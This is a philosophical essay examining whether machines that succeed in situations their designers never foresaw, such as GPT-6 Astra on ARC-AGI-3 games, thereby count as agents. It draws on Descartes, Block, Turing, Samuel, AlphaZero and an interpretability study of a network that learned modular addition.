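# Does handling situations it was never programmed for show that a machine is an agent?

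## What agency, programming and generalisation mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent, very generally, as a being with the capacity to act. Agency is that capacity, and many things that move lack it. A stone rolls when somebody kicks it and a mousetrap snaps when a mouse triggers it, but neither acts. Machine learning has given the old question of whether machines can have agency a new form, because trained systems now often do well in situations for which nobody wrote them instructions. Some people make the generalisation argument, which takes such success as proof of agency. If no designer foresaw the situation, they reason, the apt behaviour must be the machine's own, so the machine is an agent. Critics answer that a system which generalises from its training is still following a program, which its makers wrote indirectly.

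ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small computer games that test AI systems on unfamiliar tasks, is a useful test case. ARC Prize (2026) advertises the games as having "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, presses a key or clicks on a cell, and sees what changes. In the game FT09, which *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) uses as its example, the player is not told that small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it.

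ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model played another of these games, a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. The harness (the software around a model that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions) also let the model write and run code. GPT-6 Astra first wrote a program to find a way through the maze, then added rules for combat and code to predict how the patrols move. It also wrote a program to compare the predicted state of the game with the state on the screen. With a different harness, it scored 99.9 per cent on a set of games outside the public collection. Only completed levels earn credit, so it must have worked out the rules and the winning condition of nearly every game in the set.

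Did it act, or did it only run, as a dishwasher runs through its cycle?

### Three grades of agency

Whether a machine is an agent depends on what agency requires. On the standard theory of action, an agent's desires, beliefs and intentions must cause its behaviour in the right way. A machine is then an agent only if it has such mental states, and philosophers disagree about what that takes. Some think it is enough that we can predict the machine's behaviour well by ascribing these states to it, while others think it must have the right internal states. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also allows for more basic kinds of agency, which a machine might have even if it fails the standard test. So it helps to ask about each kind of agency separately.

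A system has minimal agency when it pursues goals by choosing behaviour for its effects. It need not reflect on itself or be held responsible for anything. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, uses the term for the most basic distinction between agents and things that are not agents. A glacier is not an agent because there is no standard by which it does its work well or badly. A heart has such a standard, but on Butlin's account an agent must also show instrumental behaviour, meaning behaviour produced because it leads to a later good outcome. Barandiaran and colleagues, whose 2009 account the Encyclopedia summarises, also use the term "minimal agency", but they require an agent to maintain itself through metabolism. Bacteria therefore qualify and present machines do not, however well they play games. Butlin's usage is better suited to asking whether a machine is an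 agent because it leaves the answer open.

Acting for a purpose of one's own is a stronger condition, because the purpose has to come from the system itself and not from a maker or user. A delivery robot that finds its way around a blocked street is pursuing a goal, but the goal came from the customer who supplied the address. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports a symposium at which the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre stressed this condition, arguing that AI systems interact and adapt but get their goals from outside. Jeff Sebo, another philosopher on the panel, cautioned against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, since biology and upbringing shape human aims too. Sebo's levels of agency differ from the ones used here. They start with minimal agency, add beliefs, desires and intentions, and end with the capacity to revise these in the light of reasons.

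The most demanding grade is morally responsible agency, which makes praise, blame and calls for an apology appropriate. A dog that steals a sausage acts for a purpose of its own, but hardly anyone thinks it morally guilty. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that a responsible agent must own its actions as commitments and have intrinsic intentionality. This means that its states are about something in their own right, unlike ink on a page, which has meaning only because people read it that way. Keshet denies that large language models, the text-trained networks behind today's chatbots, meet either requirement. One can accept that conclusion and still count some of them as minimal agents. Evidence that a machine has a lower grade of agency does not show that it has a higher one, so anyone who says that GPT-6 Astra "acted" should say which grade they mean.

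### Agency by degrees

Grades are thresholds, and real systems differ in more ways than thresholds can record. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper by a computer scientist and a philosopher, therefore describe each agent by a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees:

- Representation: detecting and representing features of the environment, the system's own state and the behaviours open to it.
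- Goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals, or a way of scoring outcomes, and directing internal resources at them.
- Expectation: assigning expected values to the available behaviours.
- Decision-making: selecting and starting a behaviour on the basis of those values or some other criterion.
- Planning and self-monitoring: forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time.
- Learning: noticing when outcomes depart from expectations, and revising the expectations.
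- Autonomy: exercising the other six without external control or intervention.

A motion-sensitive light switch is near the bottom of this scale. A sponge larva ranks a little higher because, although it cannot plan, it swims toward light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place to anchor on a reef. A robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and switches itself on when dust builds up ranks about as low as the larva. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny the larva or the vacuum cleaner some claim to agency. They do deny it to a grain of sand carried by a current, even if the grain follows the same path as the larva.

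GPT-6 Astra's games show traces of several of the seven. In one game, its notes recorded the player's position and the direction it was facing. In another, they listed changes to make in order, which looks like planning. The program's checks of predictions against the screen look like learning. Expectation is harder to see, because a move does not show whether anything inside the model assigned values to the alternatives.

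A machine could score high on all seven dimensions of the profile and have no purpose of its own, because goal-directedness counts goals from any source. Chai and Railton accept that humans specify most of the goals of present AI systems. A machine's profile also depends on which dimensions are chosen and how they are defined. Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* uses eight, including embodiment and reflection on one's own goals. A video recommender scores very low on both of these but high on goal-directedness. Crook defines autonomy as initiating action unprompted, so a recommender that works without supervision, but only when a user opens the page, scores low to moderate. It would score higher under Chai and Railton's definition, which is freedom from intervention.

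### Writing a rule and training a network

*Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) illustrates programming with an online shop. Its programmers write rules that map each circumstance to a response, such as adding an item to the cart when a customer clicks on it. They then write rules for awkward cases, such as a customer who tries to pay with an empty cart. This works very well for many tasks.

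Writing a rule by hand does not work for recognising a spoken word. A microphone measures a sound wave about 44,000 times a second, and nobody knows how to write a rule that decides from those numbers whether the word was "Alexa". But people can recognise the word, so they can collect recordings and label each one yes or no. These labelled recordings are the training examples. The developers then build a neural network, which is made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and the weights together determine the network's output for any input.

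At the start the weights are random and the network is useless. Developers choose an objective, a measure of how good or bad its outputs are. A learning algorithm runs some of the examples through the network, scores the results and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score. It repeats this many times with more examples. The result is a working detector whose "rule" consists of numbers that no person chose one by one. Zhang and colleagues expect the same kind of network to learn "Apricot" if it is trained on recordings of that word instead of "Alexa".

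In supervised learning, each example comes with its correct answer. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, assigned probabilities to 1,000 categories for each training picture. An algorithm then compared this output with the correct label and adjusted the classifier's weights.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from numerical rewards instead of being given correct answers. After each output, it receives a reward and faces a new situation that depends partly on that output. Over many rounds, it comes to favour outputs that lead to high total reward, including some that bring no immediate reward but make later rewards possible.

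Butlin draws the line of minimal agency between supervised learning and reinforcement learning. AlexNet's label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, so its outputs cannot be instrumental. A system that learned Atari games by reinforcement, from the pixels and the score, has to exploit the effects of its moves. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* also argues that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead are capable of something close to acting for reasons. Today's general-purpose models do not fall neatly on either side of the line. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first expose them to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, then refine them with both supervised and reinforcement learning.

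The aim of training is generalisation, which means good performance on cases the system was not trained on. Course notes from Oregon State University compare a model that merely memorises its examples to a student who learns the textbook by heart and then meets unseen questions in the exam. Developers therefore set some cases aside and test the model on these held-out cases after training.

The usual test of generalisation assumes that the held-out cases come from the training distribution, meaning the same range of cases, with the same frequencies, as the training examples. This assumption matters for the argument about agency because cases can be new to different degrees. A new photograph of a panda is new to AlexNet only in the sense that it was not among the training examples. A game with unknown rules and an unknown goal may be new in a stronger sense, depending on what was in the model's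 training data.

### Four senses of "programmed for"

The claim that a machine "was not programmed for" a situation can mean four different things: that no designer foresaw the situation, that no designer wrote the response, that neither the situation nor anything like it was in the training data, or that the designers' choices did not cause the response. People seldom need to choose between these meanings when discussing ordinary software, but in other cases one can be true while another is false.

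| Case | Did a designer foresee it? | Did a designer write the response? | Was it, or something like it, in the training data? | Did designers' choices cause the response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An online shop handles an empty cart | Yes | Yes | There was no training | Yes |
| A sorting program sorts a list nobody has seen before | Not this list | Yes, as a general rule | There was no training | Yes |
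| A word detector responds to a new speaker | Yes, as a type of case | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra wins a game outside the public collection | Not this game | No | Open to dispute | Yes |

The sorting program is a reason for caution about judging agency by what a programmer foresaw. Its author wrote one general procedure that correctly orders countless lists the author never thought of, yet hardly anyone would call the program an agent for that. Whether a situation was foreseen also depends on how specifically it is described. OpenAI's developers could well have expected their model to meet unfamiliar grid games without anticipating this particular one.

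No developer has read the trillions of examples that go into a large model, so the data can prepare it for situations that its makers never considered. The data can also cover a situation only partly. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a case involving its older puzzles, which are grids of numbers that stand for colours. The testers gave some to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think without naming the puzzles or explaining the colour code, and the model's written reasoning used the right colours anyway. The foundation inferred that puzzles of this kind were well represented in the model's training data, so the type was familiar even if each test puzzle was new.

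Causation by design is the broadest of the four senses. *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* (2018) treats programming and training as two ends of one spectrum. At the training end, the learned weights serve as the program, and the network's architecture, objective, training procedure and data serve as the programming language. Developers choose all four of these, so in this sense they programmed every response the network gives, including those that surprise them.

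Much of the dispute over the generalisation argument arises because people use "programmed" in different senses. A defender who says that nobody programmed GPT-6 Astra to win that game is making a claim about foresight or authorship. A critic who replies that somebody did is usually talking about causation, and sometimes about coverage. Both can be right about the same game. If lack of foresight were enough for agency, the sorting program would be an agent. But no machine that anyone built could be an agent if agency required that no designer's choices caused the response.

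## The generalisation argument, premise by premise

A lack of foresight is not enough for agency, so anyone who makes the generalisation argument has to say what else connects an unforeseen situation with an agent. Spelled out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. The machine acted aptly in a situation, S.
2. No designer foresaw S or supplied the response.
3. So no designer's choice of that response explains it.
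4. The best explanation is the machine's own capacity to represent the situation and select means to an end.
5. So the machine is an agent.

In this example, S is one of the games that GPT-6 Astra won. Steps 1 and 2 are facts about the game and about OpenAI's staff. Step 3 is only about who chose the winning moves. Nobody at OpenAI did, although the company's choices of data and training method helped cause the win. Step 4 is an inference to the best explanation, as when a doctor diagnoses measles because it explains the spots better than an allergy would. Such an inference can be wrong even if every observation behind it is right, and it is only as good as the alternatives considered. Here the alternatives include luck, a stored answer and a general rule that the designers wrote. Step 5 establishes minimal agency at most, since selecting means to an end is choosing behaviour for its effects.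 The argument doesn't show that the machine has a purpose of its own or bears moral responsibility.

The argument also has two readings, which people often confuse. On the evidential reading, success in new situations is a sign of agency, while on the constitutive reading, agency consists in handling new situations.

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, come close to the evidential reading. They require an agent to build a model of the world, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably perform the best one. Their example is deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. A table of memorised answers would need an entry for every combination of weather, bus delays and timing. For a missing combination, the system could only estimate an answer from nearby entries, which goes wrong when the features interact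 in ways the entries do not reveal. A system that models its surroundings can work out what to do in a case it has never met, and Adlam and colleagues find it much more like an agent for that reason. But on their account, modelling and choosing make it an agent, and its success in new cases is a result. They add that the difference comes in degrees, because a system with a model also relies on similarities to past cases.

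*The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wrote in 2014 that a generally intelligent system should handle situations "quite different from those anticipated by its creators". His claim is about general intelligence, but one could make a constitutive claim about agency by defining it in the same way. The definition would have to require the capacity to handle such situations, not a record of having handled them. As *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) points out, a system can have the capacity to achieve something that its environment prevents it from achieving. A dog that has spent its whole life in one flat is still an agent, though it has met few new situations.

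The constitutive and evidential readings fail under different conditions, so it matters which one is meant. The constitutive reading is false if we can conceive of a single machine that handles every situation without being an agent, even if nobody could build it. The evidential reading is weakened only if the machines we actually encounter might be like that.

### Descartes's universal instrument

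René Descartes used a premise of this argument to reach the opposite conclusion in Part V of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He imagined machines that looked like people and imitated their actions, and gave two ways to tell them apart from real people. First, a machine might utter words, even words that suited some physical disturbance of its parts, but it could not arrange them to answer whatever anybody said to it. Second, a machine might do some things better than any of us, but it would fail at others. Descartes argued that reason is a universal instrument that works in every kind of situation, while a machine needs a separate arrangement of its parts for each action. He thought it impossible in practice to fit enough arrangements into one machine to cover everything that happens in a life.

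So Descartes held that only reason can cope with every situation, and that no machine has reason. If a machine passed his test, he would have to give up one of these claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* concludes that if we already know something is a machine, its apt answers are evidence that there can be thinking machines. A critic can just as consistently conclude that passing does not require reason. The question matters now because large language models appear to challenge Descartes's claim, as Millière and Buckner (2026) observe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Which claim he should give up depends on how the machine passes, and the test does not reveal that.

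*Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* takes a modern Cartesian position and denies that the models pass at all. It distinguishes productivity, the power to make new structures by combining elements according to rules, from creativity. It describes creative speech as unbounded and appropriate to the situation, but not triggered by anything in it. On this view, a prompt impels a language model to respond, whereas a question at most inclines a person to answer. One might object that human speech also has causes, but too many to trace. The paper replies that we pick out these supposed causes after hearing what the person said, so they explain very little.

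Minimal agency does not depend on how that dispute is settled. A cat that runs to the kitchen at the sound of a tin is responding to a stimulus, but it is also running there to get fed. Freedom from stimuli may well matter for higher grades of agency.

### Intelligence that designers import

Each of the abilities of Descartes's machine comes from an arrangement that somebody built into it. The physicists Briegel and De las Cuevas (2013), in *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence*, describe a similar view of software, in which an agent's intelligence is "imported". The agent copes only as well as its designer anticipated the situations it would meet and built in rules for them.

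Briegel and De las Cuevas propose a different design. Its memory consists of clips, which are short fragments of past perceptions and actions, and each clip has some probability of calling up another. When the system perceives something, this excites a clip, which excites another, and so on in a random walk through memory. The system does not act on the outside world until the walk reaches a clip with a feature that triggers an action, which ends the walk. If a reward follows, the links between the relevant clips get stronger. The system can also combine old clips into new ones, and so simulate events that never happened. Briegel and De las Cuevas see an element of creativity in this, by which they mean the ability to deal with unprecedented situations and relate them to other conceivable ones.

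People designed every part of this machine, including the rules by which its memory changes. But they did not write the link between a particular situation and a particular action, which depends on the machine's experience. This is a reasonable model of what step 4 means by the machine's "own" capacity, and a designed machine can have it.

Chai and Railton make the bolder claim that it is increasingly out of date to hold the old view that algorithmic systems can yield only what somebody builds into them or feeds them. They accept that most current systems are still essentially predictors of text. But these systems have begun to generalise to novel applications, and Chai and Railton see this as a growing independence from the particular content of the human data, which they call "a degree of autonomy". Their best example is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by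 playing against itself. It made entirely novel moves, and it played better as its developers took human input away.

This is autonomy from the designers' knowledge. It differs from the freedom from intervention in Chai and Railton's seven-part profile, and also from having goals of one's own. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, but its developers still gave it the aim of winning. Independence from human data is also easy to achieve on its own, since a program that picks legal moves at random has it and plays terribly. Chai and Railton answer that a system solves problems through its own capacity, rather than by chance or manipulation, partly because it keeps adjusting when outcomes differ from what it expected. On this view, the evidence of agency is the response to feedback, and novelty is useful because it gives the system something to adjust to.

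### The pocket calculator

The simplest form of the generalisation argument leaves out steps 3 and 4: the machine did the right thing in a situation nobody foresaw, so it is an agent. The sorting program is already evidence against this, and so is a pocket calculator, for which we can count the unforeseen cases.

A calculator is not an agent, yet one with a wide enough display can correctly multiply any two eight-digit numbers, even though nobody at the factory foresaw each product. There are 90 million eight-digit numbers, and therefore about 8.1 × 10^15 ordered pairs of them. Working through one pair every second would take more than 250 million years.

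The full argument does better, because it fails for the calculator at step 4. No designer chose the number on the display, but we can explain it without supposing that the calculator represents its situation and selects means to an end. The designers supplied a rule that covers every pair of numbers. Such a rule can be short. The long multiplication that children learn at school requires a hundred single-digit products and a procedure for carrying and adding, which is enough for all 8.1 × 10^15 cases. Descartes was therefore wrong to think that a machine needs a separate arrangement for each thing it does.

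The calculator also has no goal. It does not display an answer because of what will happen next, and it would show the same total even if that total lost a shopkeeper a sale.

### Block's lookup machine

The calculator covers an enormous number of cases with one short rule. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined the opposite, a machine with a stored reply for every case. He was arguing against the idea that intelligence is just the ability to give sensible replies to whatever anybody says, a view close to Descartes's conversational test.

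Block starts from the fact that people can type only finitely many conversations in an hour. A very large team of programmers lists every one in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the second sentence. When the judge replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types out the fourth, and so on for the hour. The machine would pass as human, but Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since one of the programmers would have thought of any clever pun it made.

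Block was writing about intelligence, but his example also applies to agency. The machine is not even a minimal agent, because it types each sentence only because that sentence comes next in a matching conversation, not because of what the sentence might lead to.

The machine raises a problem for the generalisation argument because a judge cannot tell that step 2 is false of it. Its programmers anticipated everything, yet it gives good answers to questions the judge makes up on the spot, just as a machine that worked the answers out would. Behaviour alone therefore cannot establish that the designers did not supply the response, and we need to know something about how the machine was made or how it works.

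A case in one of Block's footnotes is a stronger objection to the constitutive reading. The same machine, with the same list, comes into existence by cosmic accident. Block says it would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary. It has no designers, so nobody foresaw any of the conversations or supplied any of the replies, yet it handles all of them. If agency consisted in handling unforeseen situations, this machine would be an agent. I see no good way for the constitutive reading to avoid this conclusion.

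The evidential reading is much stronger, because nobody will ever encounter a machine that looks up all its answers. Block considers the objection that an hour's conversation would require about 10^1500 stored strings, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that his argument needs only a logically possible machine. That is a fair reply when the target is a definition, but it does not help someone who wants to know whether an actual machine is looking up its answers.

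Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out how long a physically possible machine of this kind could last. If conversation carries β bits of information per second, there are 2^(βt) different conversations of t seconds, and the memory needs room for all of them. A memory of radius r that stores α bits per unit of r³ therefore runs out after

t = log₂(αr³) / β

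seconds. Shieber puts β at about 17 bits per second, which is 200 words a minute at 5 bits a word. He then assumes a memory the size of the universe, with one bit in every cube of about 10^-35 metres across. It lasts for about 37 seconds. Signals also need time to cross the memory, and allowing for this brings the limit down to about 27 seconds. Making the memory ten times wider hardly helps, because twice as long a conversation needs the square of the number of entries. So Descartes was right about machines that really do need a separate arrangement for each reply.

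This rules out pure lookup, but not every kind of cheating. Block suggests a hybrid with a smaller store of conversations and a bag of tricks. Millière and Buckner describe how the same worry has developed for language models. The models are not lookup machines, since they produce text that isn't in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. Sceptics now say that the models interpolate between memorised examples, and point out that a superficial change to a task can make performance collapse. Millière and Buckner conclude that success on a task is evidence of competence, but that further evidence can overturn it. I think this is also the right attitude to step 4.

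Some philosophers and computer scientists think Block judged his own example too quickly. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that no programmer has to invent the replies. If somebody had a program that modelled a human mind, an automatic procedure could convert it into a gigantic table that gave the same replies. McDermott argues that if we credit the original program with mental states, we cannot simply dismiss the table, which is an optimised version of it. Block could insist that looking things up is still too elementary a process. But the original program did select the replies, before the conversation began, so anyone who says that an agent must select its behaviour should say whether it can do all the selecting in advance.

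Block considers the objection that, by his reasoning, the intelligence of any machine would belong to its programmers. He answers that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, just as our intelligence is ours even if our parents did a great deal to produce it.

### A repaired version

The calculator and lookup machine examples suggest that the argument should be revised. The revised claim is that a machine is a minimal agent if it both acts appropriately in a situation that none of its designers' rules cover and selects its response to serve a goal.

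The condition about rules excludes the calculator, whose rule covers every pair of numbers, and Block's original machine, whose programmers supplied each reply. It does not exclude the accidental machine, which has no designers, but the condition about goals does, provided we can say what selecting for a goal means. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) discusses an informal definition that counts a system as an agent if it would behave differently on learning that its decisions had different effects. We can test for this by changing what an action does, letting the machine find out, and seeing whether it changes its behaviour. If we swap the left and right keys in a maze game, a player who is trying to reach the exit will soon start pressing the other key. A thermostat wired to a cooler by mistake will go on cooling a cold room. The lookup machine, accidental or not, will give the same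 replies whatever their effects.

The repaired version gives a sufficient but not a necessary condition for minimal agency. Adlam and colleagues mention a robot taxi that compares routes through a city until it finds one that arrives on time. Its designers may have written the whole procedure for comparing routes, so that no journey falls outside their rule. The taxi still selects a route based on its outcome, so it would be odd to deny it minimal agency just because its designers covered every journey.

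Novelty therefore has a more modest job than the original argument gave it. The condition about goals nearly amounts to minimal agency by itself, and the difficulty is in knowing when a machine meets it. A machine that does well where its designers supplied no rule gives us some reason to think that the selecting happened in the machine and not in their heads. To apply this to a real system, one still has to defend several premises:

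- **The designers supplied no rule for the situation.** Nobody wrote GPT-6 Astra a rule for each game, but training might be an indirect way of supplying one. This is a modern form of the objection, usually credited to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace, that machines do only what we order them to do.
- **The situation was new in the relevant sense.** A game can surprise the developers and still closely resemble something in the training data.
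- **The success was not a fluke.** A single win may be luck, so the machine has to do well across many such situations.
- **The machine represented the situation and selected its response for a goal.** Some theorems connect broad success with a world model, an internal structure that predicts how the environment will respond to actions. A system could have such a model without using it to pursue anything.
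- **A goal that came from people still counts.** This is easy to accept for minimal agency and much harder for a purpose of one's own.
- **Having a designer does not make the agency merely derived.** Block's remark about parents supports this premise, but a critic can reply that parents do not choose a child's goals in the way that developers choose a training objective.

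## Whether learning from data is still programming

The idea that a machine can do only what people tell it to do is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. To guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that the engine did not originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

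Lovelace expected the engine to do calculations that were too long for people, or in which people kept making mistakes, without anyone knowing the answers in advance. One of her examples was the motion of the moon. Astronomers had published lists of nearly 300 coefficients for it, but only about a third of the entries agreed exactly, and some differed even in sign. The engine could help with such problems as long as people knew which operations to carry out and supplied that method for it to apply. Her account describes the sorting program and the pocket calculator very well. It is less clear that it describes a trained network, because nobody has to know a method before the training starts.

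### Turing's replies

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) answered Lovelace that the evidence she had did not encourage her to believe the machines of her day could think for themselves, but that in a sense they quite possibly could. With enough storage and speed, the Analytical Engine could have imitated any digital machine that had this ability. He also considered a version of the objection on which a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he had done his calculations in a hurry and forgotten what he had assumed. He thought that people who deny machines can surprise us wrongly suppose that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Someone can know all the rules of a machine and still have to work out what it will do.

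Surprise is weak evidence of agency, though Turing was right that machines can surprise us. His own article contains a good example, which he used for a different purpose. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another one, and he defied anyone to predict its next answer from the earlier ones. Every answer would surprise an onlooker, yet the program was not even a minimal agent, because it did not choose its answers for their effects. Turing, who had the program in front of him, could have worked out any answer with enough patience. How surprising a machine is depends on how much the observer has worked out, but whether it is an agent does not depend on the observer.

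Turing suggested writing a program that resembles a child's mind and then educating it, partly with rewards that make recent behaviour more likely and punishments that make it less likely. The machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", although still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary programming, by contrast, the programmer tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing therefore thought it strange to insist that a machine taught this way does only what we know how to order it to do.

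He also asked how learning can change a machine's rules of operation if those rules already describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that those rules stay fixed and that learning changes less fundamental ones. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, under which ordinary laws come and go. A learning machine therefore always follows the fixed program that people wrote, and it may also follow rules that nobody wrote. Someone who says that it is "only following its program" has to say whether they mean the fixed program or the learned rules.

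### The draughts program that beat its author

By 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a program that learned to play draughts. It looked several moves ahead, scored each position it could reach, and chose the move that led to the best score, assuming its opponent would also play well. The score was a weighted sum of features of the board, such as which side had more pieces. Samuel supplied the rules of the game and a list of features, which he knew to be incomplete and partly redundant. The program had to learn how much most of the features mattered, and even whether they were good or bad. After eight or ten hours of machine time, it played better than he did.

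Samuel also had to give the program what he called a sense of direction. With two kings against one, nearly every move still leaves a winning position, so a program that only looks for winning positions may never win. He solved this by slightly lowering a position's score for each move between it and the result. Several of his earlier attempts at machine learning had failed because he had not dealt with this problem properly.

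Samuel himself also decided that having more pieces than the opponent was good. If he had reversed the sign of the term for piece advantage, the program would have played give-away draughts, in which players try to lose their pieces, and learning would only have made it better at losing them. So Samuel described the sign as one of the instructions that defined the machine's task.

The following year, his program became part of an argument in the journal *Science*. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, disputed the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He pointed to draughts programs that could defeat their programmers after ten to twenty hours. He thought they showed originality in their tactics and even in how they weighted different parts of their strategy, although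 the list of factors they could consider was fixed. He concluded that their makers no longer had completely effective control of them. He worried most about speed, because people might not understand what a machine was doing until long after it had done it.

Samuel replied to Wiener in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the main passage, in which Samuel restates the belief Wiener had attacked, that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in, unless it malfunctions. He argues that a machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" according to the programmer's rules. Anyone who thinks otherwise, he wrote, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

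Wiener and Samuel hardly disagreed about what the program did. Wiener was talking about its tactics and weights, and Samuel about its intentions. If Samuel's claim that "nothing comes out" covers the weights, his 1959 article contradicts it, since he did not know the right weights and left them unspecified. The claim is much more plausible about the aim of the game. The example of give-away draughts supports it, because the program would have become good at whichever game he set.

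Samuel also concedes more than he may have realised when he writes of "subsidiary intentions". He valued a king at one and a half ordinary pieces, so the program would exchange three ordinary pieces for two kings if this improved its position. He did not intend any particular exchange. The program selected it as a means to an end he had given it, and minimal agency requires nothing more. So one can agree with Samuel that the aim was his and still count his program as a minimal agent. The choice he offers between magic and an illusory will is also too narrow, because many philosophers believe that human actions are both caused and willed.

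Samuel never changed his mind. Commenting on an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) approvingly quoted its statement that the dangers of machines are not those of an independent will but of "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Wiener had written that in 1952, so Wiener was the one who had changed his mind by 1960. Samuel knew that computers had improved enormously in the meantime and expected them to take over many more human tasks, but he did not regard this as a reason to credit them with a will, so his view evidently did not depend on how well they performed.

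### What developers choose and what they leave open

Modern developers choose a network's architecture, data, objective and training procedure, but not its weights or the procedures it carries out with them. They leave much more open than Samuel did. His draughts program could adjust the importance of a feature, but he had to think of most of the candidate features. He had tried to score positions without the ordinary concepts of draughts, and none of those attempts worked.

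AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, did succeed without such concepts. Its developers gave it the rules, a network, a method for searching possible moves, and a signal at the end of each game for a win, draw or loss. They gave it no list of features, no values for the pieces, and no human games, which its predecessor AlphaGo had started from.

By a rough estimate, the signal contributed little information. Turing remarked that a pupil who receives only rewards and punishments cannot get more information from the teacher than there are rewards and punishments. AlphaZero received one result for a whole game, and because that result had three possible values, it carried at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. The results followed from the rules and from the moves the program had made on both sides of the board, so nobody at DeepMind decided them one by one.

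The program nevertheless arrived at a good deal of human chess theory. McGrath and colleagues, cited in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), found that AlphaZero learned many human chess concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 steps of training and reinvented human opening theory between steps 25,000 and 60,000. This theory was already implicit in the rules of chess, which the developers did put in. But concluding that they also put in the theory would be the mistake about knowledge that Turing described, since very few people who know the rules know how to play an opening well.

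AlphaZero is too large for anyone to have traced everything its weights do, so Nanda and colleagues chose a network small enough to reverse-engineer.

### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

Nanda and colleagues' network learned addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock whose hours run from 0 to 112. Adding 100 and 50 takes you past the top of the clock to 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. They trained the network on about 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers, or some 3,800, and tested it on the rest.

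The researchers made only a few choices themselves. They used a transformer, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, with a single layer. They trained it with a standard learning algorithm, going through the training pairs 40,000 times, and applied weight decay, a penalty that pushes the weights towards zero. They entered each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 58 comes between 57 and 59.

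The network soon got every training pair right by memorising the answers, but it did badly on the rest. At about the 10,000th pass, its accuracy on pairs it had not been trained on rose to almost 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

Nanda and colleagues examined the network's weights and the activity of its units to find out how it was now getting its answers. They found that it turned addition into rotation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, on which one adds numbers by laying lengths end to end. Rotation around a circle automatically returns to zero after 112.

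The method has three steps. The network first converts each number into a position on a circle. For a number a, this is the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency, which determines how many times one goes round the circle in counting from 0 to 113. The network represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It then combines the two numbers by means of identities that many people learn at school:

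cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

At frequency 14, 100 is at about 140 degrees and 50 is at about 70 degrees. These add up to 210 degrees, which is also the angle of 37, the right answer to 100 + 50. But 45 is at about 207 degrees, so at this frequency it scores 0.998, almost as much as 37. The network separates such close answers by using five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores only about 1.4, because at frequency 35 they are on nearly opposite sides of the circle.

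The evidence that the network works like this is unusually good. A formula with just these five frequencies accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the error on unseen pairs fell. The network's performance dropped to chance when they removed the five frequencies and improved slightly when they removed all the others.

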